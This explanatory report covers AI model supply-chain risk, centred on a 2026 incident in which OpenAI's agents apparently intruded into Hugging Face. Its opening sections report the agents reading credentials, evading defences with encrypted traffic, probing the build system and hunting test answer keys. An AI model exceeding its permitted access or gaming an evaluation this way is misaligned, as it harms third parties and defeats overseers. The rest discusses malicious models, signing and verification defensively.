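According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face's defences refused 84 operations against the stores that held credentials and cluster keys, but the agents still read one object containing 136 keys. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* concludes that once the agents could run code, they relied mainly on exposed service credentials. Hugging Face therefore had to rebuild machines and replace every credential that the agents might have copied, as well as close the two flaws in the loader.

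The recorded campaign lasted from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. Hugging Face recovered roughly 17,600 actions, 7,677 of them on 11 July, the day the agents entered its production systems. The total includes preparations on other companies' services, and most of the actions "went nowhere", according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), so the count is a poor measure of the damage. The agents stayed in the production systems for about two and a half days, over a weekend. Several security tools raised alerts, but nobody connected them while the attack was spreading.

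### Three disclosures in eleven days

On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI system had reached some internal datasets and service credentials. The company did not yet know whose model it was, and was still checking whether the intruders had reached customers' data. It advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts.

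On 21 July, OpenAI identified its own models as the intruders. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI staff had asked Hugging Face to revoke the stolen credentials and learned that it had already done so. On 27 July, Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) reconstructed the intrusion in detail. The security writer Bruce Schneier reproduces its summary, which corrects the company's original statement that both flaws in the loader were ways to run code, since one of them only disclosed files.

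According to a summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the agents reached five customer datasets whose names and files suggested a link to the test. They also read records of searches on the dataset server. Hugging Face found no access to other customer content. Dubach notes that Hugging Face first called the five datasets answer keys, but on 30 July revised its description to claim only an apparent connection to the test.

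The figure of five datasets covers only customers' content. The agents also read an internal database, secrets and some of the company's source code.

### What Hugging Face checked

Hugging Face reported on 16 July that it had "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces, and that it had verified its packages and container images (ready-made copies of software) as clean. The second claim is stronger, because the company can compare a package with a digest, a checksum recorded when it built the package, while the first depends on how thoroughly the company searched. The table gives the later findings as noze and Dubach report them.

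| What Hugging Face found | How it checked | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Its published packages and images were unchanged | It compared them with the expected digests | Whether anyone altered images that it had not published |
| Nobody had tampered with its source code | It reviewed commits, branches and automated workflows | Little, if the review covered every repository the agents could reach |
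| Nobody had copied its internal database in bulk | It examined records of network traffic | Whether smaller amounts left the company |
| The agents had not written to that database | It examined the machines they had used | Whether they used a machine that it missed |

The source-code review was essential because the agents had obtained permission to change code. They opened a pull request, a proposal to change a project's files, to see how the company's automatic build system would respond. The company found that no unauthorised change resulted, but it did not say the agents had been unable to make one.

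The logs were also hard to search because the agents had split up and encrypted much of their traffic. An ordinary search found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, according to noze. Hugging Face found the rest after working out the encryption with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It had first tried Anthropic's models, but they refused much of the work because it involved real attack code.

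### Who else could verify it

Hugging Face hired outside forensic specialists and informed law enforcement. OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its understanding of what the models had done in both companies' networks. These specialists may have seen the necessary logs, but they were working for the companies involved. In mid-August Dubach found no published results from them.

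A team from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research also spent six days at OpenAI investigating, and reported on how the agents had behaved and cooperated, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). Their findings are useful evidence about the intruders but don't replace an audit of the files on the hub.

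The agents had stored tools and stolen files in public Hugging Face repositories, and a security company collected 510 objects from two of them. The company's account, *Dead drops in public*, is a sponsored article in SC Media, but it draws on files that neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI had selected. The files cover less than nine hours on 11 and 12 July and include evidence of a change to a container image. The company could not determine the purpose of the change. This does not contradict Hugging Face's finding, which concerned published images, but an independent audit could settle the question.

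The repositories also contained working credentials, which anyone who found them could have used. One cloud credential remained valid for several hours after the agents uploaded it, and a database password had no expiry date. Hugging Face had sent the files to VirusTotal for routine malware scanning, so VirusTotal's subscribers could obtain copies. Nobody has reported that a third party used the credentials, but reconstructing the agents' actions would not necessarily reveal such use. Comparing digests, however, would expose a changed package no matter who had changed it.

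Users can do part of this checking themselves. Anyone who saved a package or model before 9 July can compare it with the current version, and a model's publisher can compare the files on the hub with the originals. But most users have no reason to keep such copies, and no outsider is likely to have them for millions of repositories.

### If the agents had changed a popular model

The public accounts report write access to Hugging Face's source code but not to the model repositories. Source code may be the more valuable target, because an attacker who slipped malicious code into a release of a library such as Transformers could run it on every machine that installed and used that release, even if the user loaded only safetensors files. The accounts do not establish that the agents could have published such a release.

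An attacker with write access to popular model repositories could have replaced the weights, added a pickle, altered a chat template or changed the remote code. The most popular pickle file in Qin and colleagues' survey had 7.2 million downloads a month. At that rate, a malicious replacement would have had 600,000 downloads in two and a half days. It would have infected far fewer machines, partly because PyTorch's restricted loader refuses ordinary pickle payloads.

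Whether anyone noticed would have depended on how the attacker made the change. An ordinary edit creates a new commit, which the model's owner might recognise as someone else's work. People who load the model by name alone would probably not have noticed the change, while those who had specified an older commit would have kept receiving the old files.

An intruder who controlled the hub's storage might instead have replaced a file without creating a commit. Git calculates a commit's identifying code from the commit's contents, which for a large file include a checksum that the replacement would not match. Only users whose software compared the downloaded file with that checksum, or who had recorded their own checksum earlier, would have been alerted. A first-time user would have had to rely on the hub for both the file and the checksum, unless the publisher had signed the model with a key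 kept elsewhere.

Even a user who noticed a changed checksum would not know what the change did, especially if the attacker had trained a backdoor into the weights.

The agents do not seem to have been pursuing any of this. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's reconstruction, told Fortune that the agents had made every destructive request to the cloud service as a dry run, which simulates an action without carrying it out. But the security company writing in SC Media found that the agents' tools far exceeded what they needed to find test answers, and could have served an attacker with much broader aims. The hub's users were therefore safe partly because the agents were looking for test answers, and not only because of the company's defences.

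### A single point of failure

Users normally rely on Hugging Face for a model's files, its history, the identity of its publisher and the scanners' warnings, so an intruder with enough control over the hub could undermine all of these for every user. An attacker who steals a publisher's access token from the hub can also use it later to upload files under the publisher's name, which is why Hugging Face, while still investigating, told users to replace their tokens.

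Hugging Face had already detected unauthorised access to Spaces in 2024. Applications there often need passwords for other services, which the applications' owners store on the hub as "secrets". Techzine's *Hugging Face discovers potential breach in its Spaces platform* reports that an unnamed third party had apparently accessed some of them. Such secrets can open accounts on other services, so a breach of the hub can cause harm elsewhere too.

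The 2024 case is less certain than the July 2026 breach, because Techzine describes it as a possible breach and does not identify anyone whose account the intruder used. It also involved secrets that users had stored on the hub, while the agents in 2026 mainly used the company's own credentials. In both cases the danger to users came from the hub's systems, so choosing a reputable publisher or a safe file format would not have removed it.

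### The flaw in the package proxy

The breach also involved a previously unknown flaw in JFrog's Artifactory, a program that can act as a package proxy. A package proxy fetches packages from public registries and keeps copies, so an organisation's machines can install them without contacting the registries directly. The models exploited the flaw inside OpenAI's network, not at Hugging Face. JFrog confirmed this and released fixes, according to The Hacker News.

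It is still unclear which vulnerability records (CVEs) describe the flaw. The release notes for Artifactory 7.161.15 list eight CVEs credited to OpenAI (Willison, 2026), but The Hacker News found that neither company had linked any particular record to the breach. OpenAI mentioned one flaw in the proxy, while JFrog referred to several. An organisation that runs its own copy of Artifactory therefore cannot check whether it is safe by looking up a single CVE, and should install the fixed release for its version. JFrog has already protected its cloud customers. It has not said whether anyone exploited the flaws outside OpenAI's test.

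## Why disclosures outnumber confirmed victims

Scanners have flagged tens of thousands of models on Hugging Face, and researchers have found working payloads in some of them. But none of the public accounts described so far confirms that a model from the hub infected the computer of a stranger who loaded it. The confirmed live attacks reached victims through packages or, in July 2026, through a dataset that Hugging Face's servers processed.

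There are five plausible explanations, and a simple equation helps to keep them apart. The number of publicly confirmed victims is

C = A × v × q,

where A is the number of attacks aimed at real users, v is the average number of people each attack infects, and q is the share of infections that someone confirms in public. If criminals have cheaper routes, A is small. If Hugging Face removes malicious files before many people load them, v is small. If nobody traces or reports the infections, q is small. False flags and researchers' experiments leave C unchanged, but they add to the number of findings that people compare it with.

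### The study of 16,977 flagged models

The October 2026 study by Nguyen and colleagues gives the most complete account of what happens to models after a scanner flags them. The researchers searched GitHub for the models' names and used Hugging Face's records to find Spaces that mentioned them and models that others had fine-tuned from them.

| Where the researchers looked | Flagged models found there | Extent |
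|---|---|---|
| Public code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 occurrences in 5,040 repositories |
| GitHub repositories that also publish packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages from 111 repositories |
| Models fine-tuned from a flagged model | 136 (0.8%) | 419 models with 22,963 downloads |
| Applications (Spaces) on Hugging Face | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

The most cited model is a small model that Hugging Face publishes for automated tests. The second is distilbert-student, which classifies text as positive or negative. It had more than 655,000 downloads, and its name appeared in 449 repositories and 82 Spaces. One of the repositories belongs to Activepieces, a program for automating office work. Its developers use the classifier in a plug-in and publish the program as a container image. Other people had fine-tuned 24 models from the classifier, only four of which had moved to safetensors.

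The researchers then examined how programs load flagged models. They took 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories, excluding test files, and replaced the name of every flagged model with the same placeholder. They turned each file into a graph that links a value to the functions that use it and the conditions that control it. A program searched the graphs for structures that recurred around the placeholder and found 809. Removing those contained in larger ones left 195.

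In the simplest structure, the programmer passes the model's name straight to a loading function. In others, the name first goes into a variable or through a helper function, or loading depends on a practical condition, such as whether the computer already has a copy. No recurring structure checks the file's checksum or origin. Because the method looks for common patterns, it could miss a few careful programmers, and Nguyen and colleagues do not claim that nobody checks.

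The study also counted 554 places where a program loaded a flagged model using a method relevant to the flag, and judged 553 of them unsafe. The 553 include calls to torch.load that omit weights_only and calls to from_pretrained that do not require safetensors. PyTorch and Transformers now have safer defaults, so some of this code is probably safe with up-to-date versions of those libraries. The 48 calls that set trust_remote_code to true are more worrying, because the programmer explicitly allowed the repository's code to run.

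Even an unsafe line of code does not prove that anyone was harmed. The code may belong to an abandoned student project, or the model it loads may be harmless. The package figure is less precise, since Nguyen and colleagues counted every package from a repository that mentions a flagged model, whether or not the package contains the model. But their search could not find model names that a program assembles while running, so the true number of references is probably higher. They say their counts approximate potential exposure and do not imply confirmed exploitation.

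### False flags

If most flags are false, many flagged models should be popular and used without trouble, and close inspection should clear most of them. The evidence fits both predictions. Qin and colleagues inspected 21 "unsafe" files, most of them YOLO models, and cleared them all. The most reused model in the exposure study, Ultralytics' YOLO11, is also from the YOLO family and has 100 models fine-tuned directly from it.

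The flag on the classifier distilbert-student is also probably a false positive, if it is read as a warning of malice. The study says at one point that Hugging Face's scanner identified "confirmed malicious artifacts", but the study's description of this model mentions only a pickle that could run code, and Protect AI's rule applies regardless of intent. If a model with 655,000 downloads contained a password stealer, users would probably have complained by now.

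JFrog estimated that more than 96% of "unsafe" labels were wrong. If the same rate applied to the 16,977 flagged models, fewer than 700 would be correctly flagged. JFrog assessed a different set of labels, so this calculation is only an illustration, but it shows that false flags could make up most of the largest totals and still leave hundreds of correctly flagged models to explain.

False flags cannot explain why the 2026 campaigns have no confirmed victims, because investigators read that malware and described what it stole.

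### Experiments and the rewards for publishing them

When researchers upload a model as an experiment, they are likely to use a harmless payload, label the upload openly and explain what they did. Many of the 2024 findings fit this description, including most of the hundred models JFrog reported.

Public catalogues of attacks also contain many experiments. *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, labels each case study "Incident" or "Exercise". Cases labelled "Incident" do not necessarily have a known victim. In one, someone flooded VirusTotal with altered copies of one ransomware program, and the entry describes no loss.

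The ten newest case studies in the July 2026 edition of the catalogue are all exercises. Two of them concern model supply chains: Pillar Security's poisoned chat templates, which it tested with Fujitsu, and Unit 42's takeover of abandoned Hugging Face names. The catalogue had 33 case studies in October 2025, and its numbering had reached CS0067 by July 2026, so it had roughly doubled in nine months. Part of that growth comes from researchers' exercises, so it doesn't show that real attacks rose at the same rate.

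An entry's wording can also mislead readers. Prompt Risk DB's *Organization Confusion on Hugging Face* reproduces an ATLAS case study in which a researcher put a remote-control program into a model and uploaded it again. The entry includes the statement that "the victim's AI model supply chain is now compromised", but identifies no user who loaded the model. The AI Incident Database, another public catalogue, covers PoisonGPT, which was also a demonstration, so its entries cannot be counted as victims either.

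ATLAS separately grades the evidence for each technique. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines a "Feasible" technique as one that has worked in a research setting, a "Demonstrated" one as effective in an exercise on a realistic system, and a "Realized" one as used by an attacker in a real incident. The grades indicate whether attackers have used a technique, but they do not measure how often, because a single incident is enough for the highest grade.

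Security companies also have commercial reasons to publish. A finding brings press coverage and shows customers that the company's product works. Trend Micro promoted its risk-management product in the same text that announced its ATLAS case study, which describes how an attacker could poison a company's model development. The company pointed out that MITRE had accepted only 31 case studies since 2020 and called its contribution "both rare and highly impactful". HiddenLayer lists its discovery of malicious pickle files on VirusTotal among the reasons for security managers to take attacks on AI seriously.

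These motives do not make the findings false, and HiddenLayer and JFrog exposed two of the 2026 campaigns. But they do lead the public to hear more about demonstrations than about victims. A company can publish a demonstration as soon as it works, because it controls both the attack and the evidence. A victim has to notice the infection, trace its source and then admit to it, which may be embarrassing in front of customers.

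Experiments therefore account for much of the 2024 record and for many catalogue entries, but not for the password stealers of 2026. Attackers may also later use techniques that researchers have demonstrated. Pillar Security demonstrated its poisoned templates in July 2025, and sixteen months later Mir2k and timdedid were using poisoned templates against real users. The accounts contain no information on whether the attackers had read the research.

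### Cheaper routes for criminals

If criminals avoid models because other attacks pay better, attacks on software packages should be much more common than attacks on models. Attacks through model hubs should also rely more on familiar malware and ordinary deception than on elaborate manipulation of model weights.

The first prediction agrees with a count by the security company Rubrik. *Software supply chain report* (Malik, 2026) covers more than 400 software supply-chain incidents between 1 January and 28 July 2026. In the same period, only two live campaigns described in this reference report used a model to attract victims: the fake Qwen2 model and the fake Privacy Filter. The ratio of 200 to one is very rough, because Rubrik is a vendor, its list draws on reported incidents across the whole software industry, and an "incident" may not have had a victim. Far more people also watch package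 registries than model repositories. Still, differences in counting alone are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

The campaigns also fit the second prediction. They relied on scripts, pasted commands and ordinary malware, and none is known to have used a backdoor in the weights.

One of the 2026 cases counts against this explanation, or at least against expecting it to last. The AI agent ARTEX published 13 repositories in one day. If agents can do this easily, the effort of writing an attack will matter less, although the attacker would still have to persuade people to load the model.

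Widespread use of dependency cooldowns could test this explanation more directly. If package attacks become less profitable as a result, criminals who chose them only because they were easiest should move towards model hubs.

### Removal before many people load the file

Quick removal would explain the lack of confirmed victims if few people downloaded the malicious models before they were taken down. In the 2026 campaigns, the known times that malicious models stayed online range from less than a day to about two weeks.

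These times are short, but the malicious versions of LiteLLM reached many organisations in under three hours in March. The download rate matters as much as the time online. At about 780 downloads a minute, LiteLLM would have taken two and a half minutes to reach the 1,946 downloads that Mir2k's models had collected by 27 November. Removing an obscure model after a week may therefore prevent a larger share of the possible infections than removing a popular package after an hour.

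Removal times are also a biased sample, because investigators can measure them only for uploads that somebody noticed. A model whose payload looks normal could stay online for years without being counted. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (November 2026), a study of a detector that monitors models as they run, reports four samples of real malware, which its authors passed to Hugging Face. The repository that Ali reported in May showed that a scanner's warning does not guarantee removal either.

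Deleting a repository doesn't remove existing copies. A company that downloaded the model may still have it in a cache, on a shared drive or inside a container image. Nguyen and colleagues found five repositories that shipped production container images containing distilbert-student, so deleting that model from the hub would leave it in those images. Deletion can also make investigation harder, because outsiders lose access to the file, its history and its discussion page unless someone has saved them.

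Removal probably limited infections in several of the 2026 campaigns by leaving attackers only a few days to find victims. But it cannot fully explain why there are no confirmed victims, because some people downloaded the models before they were removed.

### Infections that nobody traces

When someone requests a file, Hugging Face can record the time, the IP address and, if the user was logged in, the account. Once the file is on the user's computer, Hugging Face cannot see whether the user opened it, which operating system the computer had, or whether the payload ran.

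An exception is when attackers store stolen data on the hub itself, as ARTEX's payload and the js-logger-pack malware were designed to do. The hub's own servers may then hold evidence of theft. The two places that ARTEX had prepared for stolen data were empty, which is better evidence that there were no victims than any download count, though it covers only one campaign.

Most victims would have little evidence of the attack. A model that steals a browser's saved passwords can still work normally, and the thief may use the passwords weeks later. The victim would probably suspect a phishing email or a website leak before suspecting a model they had loaded the previous month. Even FutureSearch, whose machine crashed minutes after LiteLLM's malware started, first blamed a fault in Claude Code.

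Tools such as pip-audit, npm audit and GitHub's Dependabot compare a software project's packages with published warnings and alert developers to any matches. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that equivalent tools for models either do not exist or are not yet mature. No common record links a flagged model to the programs, fine-tuned models and applications that use it. The researchers had to combine several unconnected sources to find those links, and a hub that wanted to warn everyone affected would have to do the same.

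A calculation shows how little the absence of confirmed victims can rule out. Suppose that m people have been infected and that each infection has a chance q of becoming public. If the cases are independent, the probability that none becomes public is

(1 − q)^m.

If each infection has a probability q of becoming public, the chance of seeing no confirmed cases falls below 5% at about 3/q infections. If one infection in ten became public, having no confirmed cases would make more than about 30 infections unlikely. If only one in a hundred did, there could have been 300, and if one in a thousand did, 3,000.

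Nobody knows q for malicious models, and infections may not be discovered independently of one another. A stolen archive linked the March attack on LiteLLM to some 2,500 corporate domains at once, nearly five months after the attack. A single archive could likewise reveal many victims of a campaign that used models, and all of them could remain unknown until someone finds it.

Very many hidden infections should still leave some traces. Users would report strange behaviour, antivirus companies would find the same program on many machines, and investigators would see data stolen by the malware being sold. The accounts of the 2026 campaigns include no confirmed reports of this kind. Their absence makes thousands of infections hard to believe, but it is much weaker evidence against a few dozen.

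### Who has to report an attack

A victim who does trace an infection may not have to tell anyone. Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of software and connected devices, has required manufacturers that sell such products in the EU to report some security problems. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, they must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents that affect a product's security. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of one and a full notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix for a vulnerability, or within a month for an incident.

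*Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, gives the law's definition of exploitation, which closely resembles the one used for CISA's catalogue. A laboratory demonstration would not meet this definition. Neither would most malicious uploads, because they are harmful files, not defects in a product.

Malicious models could still cause an incident that a manufacturer must report. Suppose a company sells translation software in Germany, and a malicious model runs on the server that builds new versions. If the attacker could have added code to the software, the company would probably have to report a severe incident. If an employee instead loaded the model on a personal laptop and had private passwords stolen, the Act would not require a report unless the theft also threatened the product. Other laws, such as those on personal data, might apply.

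The Act places few duties on the people and sites that distribute free models. Merely hosting products on an open repository does not count as making them available on the market, according to the text reproduced in Prighter's *Recital 20*. A hub becomes a distributor only if it supplies the software in the course of a commercial activity. The Act also exempts people who contribute code to open-source products that are not their responsibility, according to a passage quoted in GitHub's *What the EU’s new software legislation means for developers* (2024).

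The Commission's guidance of July 2026 keeps most free open-source software outside the Act, according to Open Source For You. The Act still covers projects that charge for software, sell a paid enterprise edition or make money from services through the software. The maintainers of two packages that do the same job could therefore have different duties depending on how they earn money.

Organisations that support open-source projects without selling them, which the Act calls stewards, do not have to report until 11 December 2027. ENISA plans to let anyone voluntarily report flaws, threats, incidents and near misses, but its reporting platform did not yet offer this as of 15 October 2026, so a hobbyist whose computer was infected by a model could not report it there.

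Some manufacturers may also fail to report because they do not know the rules. *The September 2026 CRA Deadline* (2026), by Greenbone, which sells security software, cites a survey in which 66% of software producers were unfamiliar with the Act. The survey predates the deadline, so awareness may have improved since.

The notifications go to national cybersecurity teams and normally to ENISA, not directly to the public. ENISA publishes fixed vulnerabilities in a European database and must prepare a trend report every two years, the first by September 2028. If that report lists malicious models as a separate cause, it could show how often manufacturers have traced an incident to one. It would still leave out most infections on the computers of people who only use models.

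## How supply-chain risk is assessed

An organisation that loads public models cannot look up its chance of infection, because so few infections become public. It can still find out what it loads, what those files are able to do, and what an attacker would gain from the machine that loads them. Suppose an insurer wants a language model to summarise customers' letters, and an employee has found a GGUF version of a well-known model on Hugging Face. An assessment would go through these steps:

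1. **Inventory.** List the GGUF file, the chat template inside it, the program that will run it, that program's packages, and the original model that someone converted. Record the exact commit, a hash (checksum) of each file, and every machine that gets a copy.
2. **Publisher and provenance.** Find out who made the original and who made the conversion, who are often different people. Start from the original maker's own website, because a name, a download count or a place on the trending list is easy to fake.
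3. **Format and code execution.** Check whether anything runs during loading, such as a pickle, remote code or a setup script. For a GGUF file, read the template too.
4. **Scan result.** Treat a warning as a reason to look for another model or investigate. A clean result covers only the methods that the scanner looks for, and pickle scanners passed Mir2k's poisoned GGUF files.
5. **Privileges of the loading machine.** List the files, passwords and networks that the program can reach, and whether the model can run commands.
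6. **Consequences.** Work out what the insurer would lose if all of those fell into a stranger's hands, and how long it would take to replace the passwords and rebuild the machines.

The first four steps concern how likely an attack is, and the last two concern how much damage it would do. When the likelihood is poorly known, the last two steps deserve more time than they usually get, because the insurer can learn nearly everything about its own machines.

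An inventory also has to trace the model the employee found back to its parent models. Of the 16,977 flagged models that Nguyen and colleagues studied, 3,765 named a parent model on Hugging Face, and 57 of those had a flagged parent. Most of the packages that mentioned flagged models were container images, so searching ordinary disks for model files could miss copies inside the images.

### Limiting what a model can reach

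Isolation means running a model where it can do little harm, for example in a virtual machine that holds no passwords and can connect only to a few listed addresses. It helps even when nobody recognises the attack, but it provides no evidence about the model.

The insurer could load the GGUF file on a machine that receives letters and returns summaries. Malware there could still read the letters, but it would find no keys to the claims database and would have trouble sending data out. The list of permitted addresses should allow downloads from Hugging Face but not uploads; otherwise it would not stop a payload like ARTEX's.

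Isolating a program does not protect the secrets it needs to work. LiteLLM's gateway, for example, needs the passwords for an organisation's models, so an attacker who compromised the gateway could still reach them if it were isolated. Isolation also does not prevent harmful output. If a poisoned template makes a model add a malicious script to a web page, the script leaves the isolated environment when the developer publishes the page.

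### Hashes and pinned versions

A hash can show that a file is identical to one examined earlier, and pinning a model to an exact commit serves a similar purpose. Neither shows that the examined version was safe. If the first download is malicious and its hash is recorded, the same malicious file will pass every later check against that hash.

Servers often do not verify the model files they load. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, examined KServe, a widely used program for running models on groups of servers. In its usual setup, each new copy of a service downloads its model from a storage site or hub under a name that may later point to different files. Nothing compares the files with an expected hash, so the service will start even if they have changed.

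Kliukovkin proposed that the operator write the expected hash into the service's configuration, and that the downloader refuse to start the model if the files don't match it. KServe's developers were still reviewing the proposal when he wrote. In his tests, hashing the files while they downloaded added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, whereas hashing them in a separate pass afterwards added up to 53%. Another program with access to the same storage could still alter the files after the check and before the model server reads them.

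### What a signature proves

A digital signature also identifies who approved the files. The publisher's software hashes every file in the release, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest with a private key. The user's software recomputes the hashes and checks the signature with the matching public key. The public key can be shared with anyone because it can't be used to forge a signature. HMAC is useless on a public hub because it uses the same key to create and check codes, so any user who could check a file could also forge its code.

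The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released version 1.0 of its model-signing software on 4 April 2025. The software works with models of any format and size and accepts several kinds of key, according to *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025). Publishers can also sign with Sigstore, a free service. Sigstore ties a short-lived key to an identity the signer has logged in with and records the signature in a public log (*Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age*, 2026). The publisher then has no permanent key to guard and can watch the log for signatures it did not make.

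The verification command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* requires the user to state whose signature they expect and which login service confirms that person's identity. Without this check, the user would accept any valid signature, including one from Mir2k, who could have signed the poisoned models as easily as anyone else.

A signature shows where a file came from, but a harmful file can have a genuine origin. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) divides signed statements about a model into three kinds: integrity claims, that the model has a certain hash; provenance claims, that a certain process made it from certain inputs; and property claims, such as that it reached a certain score on a test. The signature proves who made the claim, but whether the claim is true depends on the signer's honesty and competence. The coalition suggests that users stop trusting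 anyone who makes a false claim. This would hurt a company with a reputation, but not someone using a newly opened account.

Signing protects users from a compromised hub altering a model only if they check the signature and have learned the signer's correct identity somewhere other than the hub. The coalition's claim that this risk is "completely eliminated" is therefore too strong. After a break-in like the one in July 2026, users who met both conditions could verify their models without relying on Hugging Face's own investigation. The coalition recommends checking the signature right after the download and, ideally, again just before loading the model.

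According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), signing only the weights leaves an attacker free to change the templates and configuration files around them. Signing and checking the whole release would prevent the attack in that study, but publishers on open hubs rarely do so because they treat templates as freely editable files.

### The signed model and the one people run

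Signing runs into a further difficulty with quantised models like the insurer's. The maker may sign the full-precision weights, but somebody else then rounds them and publishes the smaller file that people actually run. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, write this file as

Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E).

T is the quantisation process, W is the full-precision weights, and θ is the recipe for rounding them. C is the calibration data used to identify which weights matter most, M is the tokenizer, template and other metadata, and E is the software and hardware environment.

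The maker's signature on a model's original weights does not cover a quantised version. The person who made the quantised version can sign it too, but a dishonest person could sign a backdoored file just as validly. To check that the quantised version came from the original weights, somebody has to repeat the quantisation and compare the results byte for byte.

Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories in August 2026 to check whether publishers disclose enough for this. Of the 198 with usable files, none recorded all the necessary information. The weights and calibration data were obtainable for 148, but only 19 model cards stated which llama.cpp release was used for the conversion, and none described the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings.

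The count is zero partly because GGUF has no field for the build environment, and it does not make any of the 198 repositories suspicious. Liu and Tsai also tried to reproduce files from four repositories that disclosed their inputs. Using only the information in the model card, they reproduced none of the files in a popular 4-bit format. When they added a compiler setting that affects rounding and, for some models, the exact recipe for each block of weights, they reproduced seven of eight quantised files exactly on x86 processors, the kind in most PCs, and five of eight on Arm processors.

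Small differences in rounding matter because the program searches for the best scale for each block of weights, and a tiny change in the arithmetic can make it choose a different one. One compiler setting made the output identical on all the platforms tested and worsened the model's perplexity by only 0.06%. Without identical output, a verifier has to decide whether a difference comes from tampering. A statistical test could detect randomly scattered tampering above a certain level, but a targeted edit evaded it.

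Even an exact match would not show that a model is safe, because its maker could have designed the original weights to become harmful when quantised correctly, as in the *Mind the Gap* experiments.

### Build records and bills of materials

A build attestation is a signed record of how someone made a file. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories*, SLSA, a widely used framework for these records, covers the build system's identity, the instructions and settings it used, and hashes of the components that went into the file. Users can compare these details with what they expected, and this check could have exposed the false repository in the October attack on LiteLLM.

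A similar record for a model could name the training program and give a hash of the dataset. If a dataset turned out to be poisoned, an investigator could use these records to find every model trained on it. The hash would not reveal the poisoning, because if 250 malicious documents were in the dataset from the start, the hash would have been computed with them included.

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components of a software product. The main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, can describe models as well as ordinary software. On 12 May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published guidance on what an SBOM for an AI system should contain. It groups the entries into seven clusters: the SBOM itself, the system as a whole, its models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance.

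For each model, the guidance asks for details including its name, version, producer, hash and lineage, such as the earlier model from which someone fine-tuned it. The bill of materials should also carry its author's signature. These entries would be a good start on the insurer's inventory. When another malicious model was discovered, the insurer could search its bills for the model's hash instead of searching every disk. But a bill contains only what its author knew and chose to include, and a signature does not show that the contents are accurate.

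The G7 guidance is voluntary, and ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, expects it to change as the technology does, according to *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026). CISA and agencies in other countries followed on 29 July with guidance for all software, *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, by contrast, requires manufacturers to include an SBOM in a product's technical documentation, as the Australian Cyber Security Centre notes.

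None of these documents fully covers quantised models. Liu and Tsai found that no specification they examined requires publishers to link a quantised file to the calibration data used to make it. A draft internet standard would record hashes of the original weights, the quantised file and the quantisation program, but nobody could rebuild the program on another machine from its hash alone.

### How many publishers and users do this

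Signing is furthest along where one company controls the catalogue. NVIDIA has built signing into the publishing process for every model in its NGC catalogue. OpenSSF has also tested a prototype that automatically signs models as they are uploaded to Kaggle, Google's site for datasets and models. Automatic signing seems the most promising approach for a public hub, since hobbyists are unlikely to learn about signing keys on their own.

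Signature checking lags behind model signing. Kliukovkin writes that enforcement "remains manual" when servers download models, even those signed by NVIDIA. An unchecked signature can help investigators after an attack but does not prevent one.

These accounts don't include the share of Hugging Face models that had signatures in 2026. The closest figure is Liu and Tsai's zero out of 198, which measures something stricter. They contrast it with Debian, a version of Linux whose developers spent a decade making software builds repeatable. In Debian's continuous tests, more than 96% of packages in one recent release are identical when rebuilt.

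### What the risk frameworks can tell an assessor

Organisations often begin with a published framework instead of their own records. MITRE's *AI Supply Chain Compromise* describes the risk as a technique attackers use to get into a system through AI hardware, data, software or the model itself. insidejob's *AI Supply Chain Compromise*, an unofficial copy of the entry in the ATLAS catalogue, labels the technique "Realized", MITRE's highest grade of evidence.

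That label is based on incidents but applies to the whole technique, so an attack on a Python package would be enough to justify it even if no model had ever infected anyone. In *MITRE ATLAS*, a talk about recent malicious attacks, Liaghati (2025) likewise gave the example of attacks on the systems that host AI, and noted that these were not part of the model. The catalogue divides the technique into six subdivisions, and an assessor should use the one that matches the component being assessed. MITRE has added a filter for the grades of evidence, according to Cunningham (2026), but does not rank the techniques.

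OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, ranks the supply chain third in the 2025 edition of its top ten risks for applications built on language models. The order mainly reflects the judgement of the specialists who contribute to the list, so third place cannot be converted into a probability. In its AI Risk Management Framework, NIST, the American standards agency, asks organisations to identify, measure and manage their own risks, including those from other people's software and data. The framework does not rank risks.

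All three are useful for checking that an assessment has not left something out, but the insurer cannot use any of them to estimate how often to expect a malicious model.

### Five hundred unfamiliar repositories

Consider a team that loads n unfamiliar repositories a year. If each has the same chance p of being malicious, independently of the others, the chance that the team loads at least one malicious repository is

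1 − (1 − p)^n.

Düzgün found five malicious GGUF repositories on 26 November 2026. Taking the number of GGUF repositories on the hub as 226,310, that is one in 45,262. For a team that loads 500 a year, the chance is about 1.1%. Other values of p give very different results:

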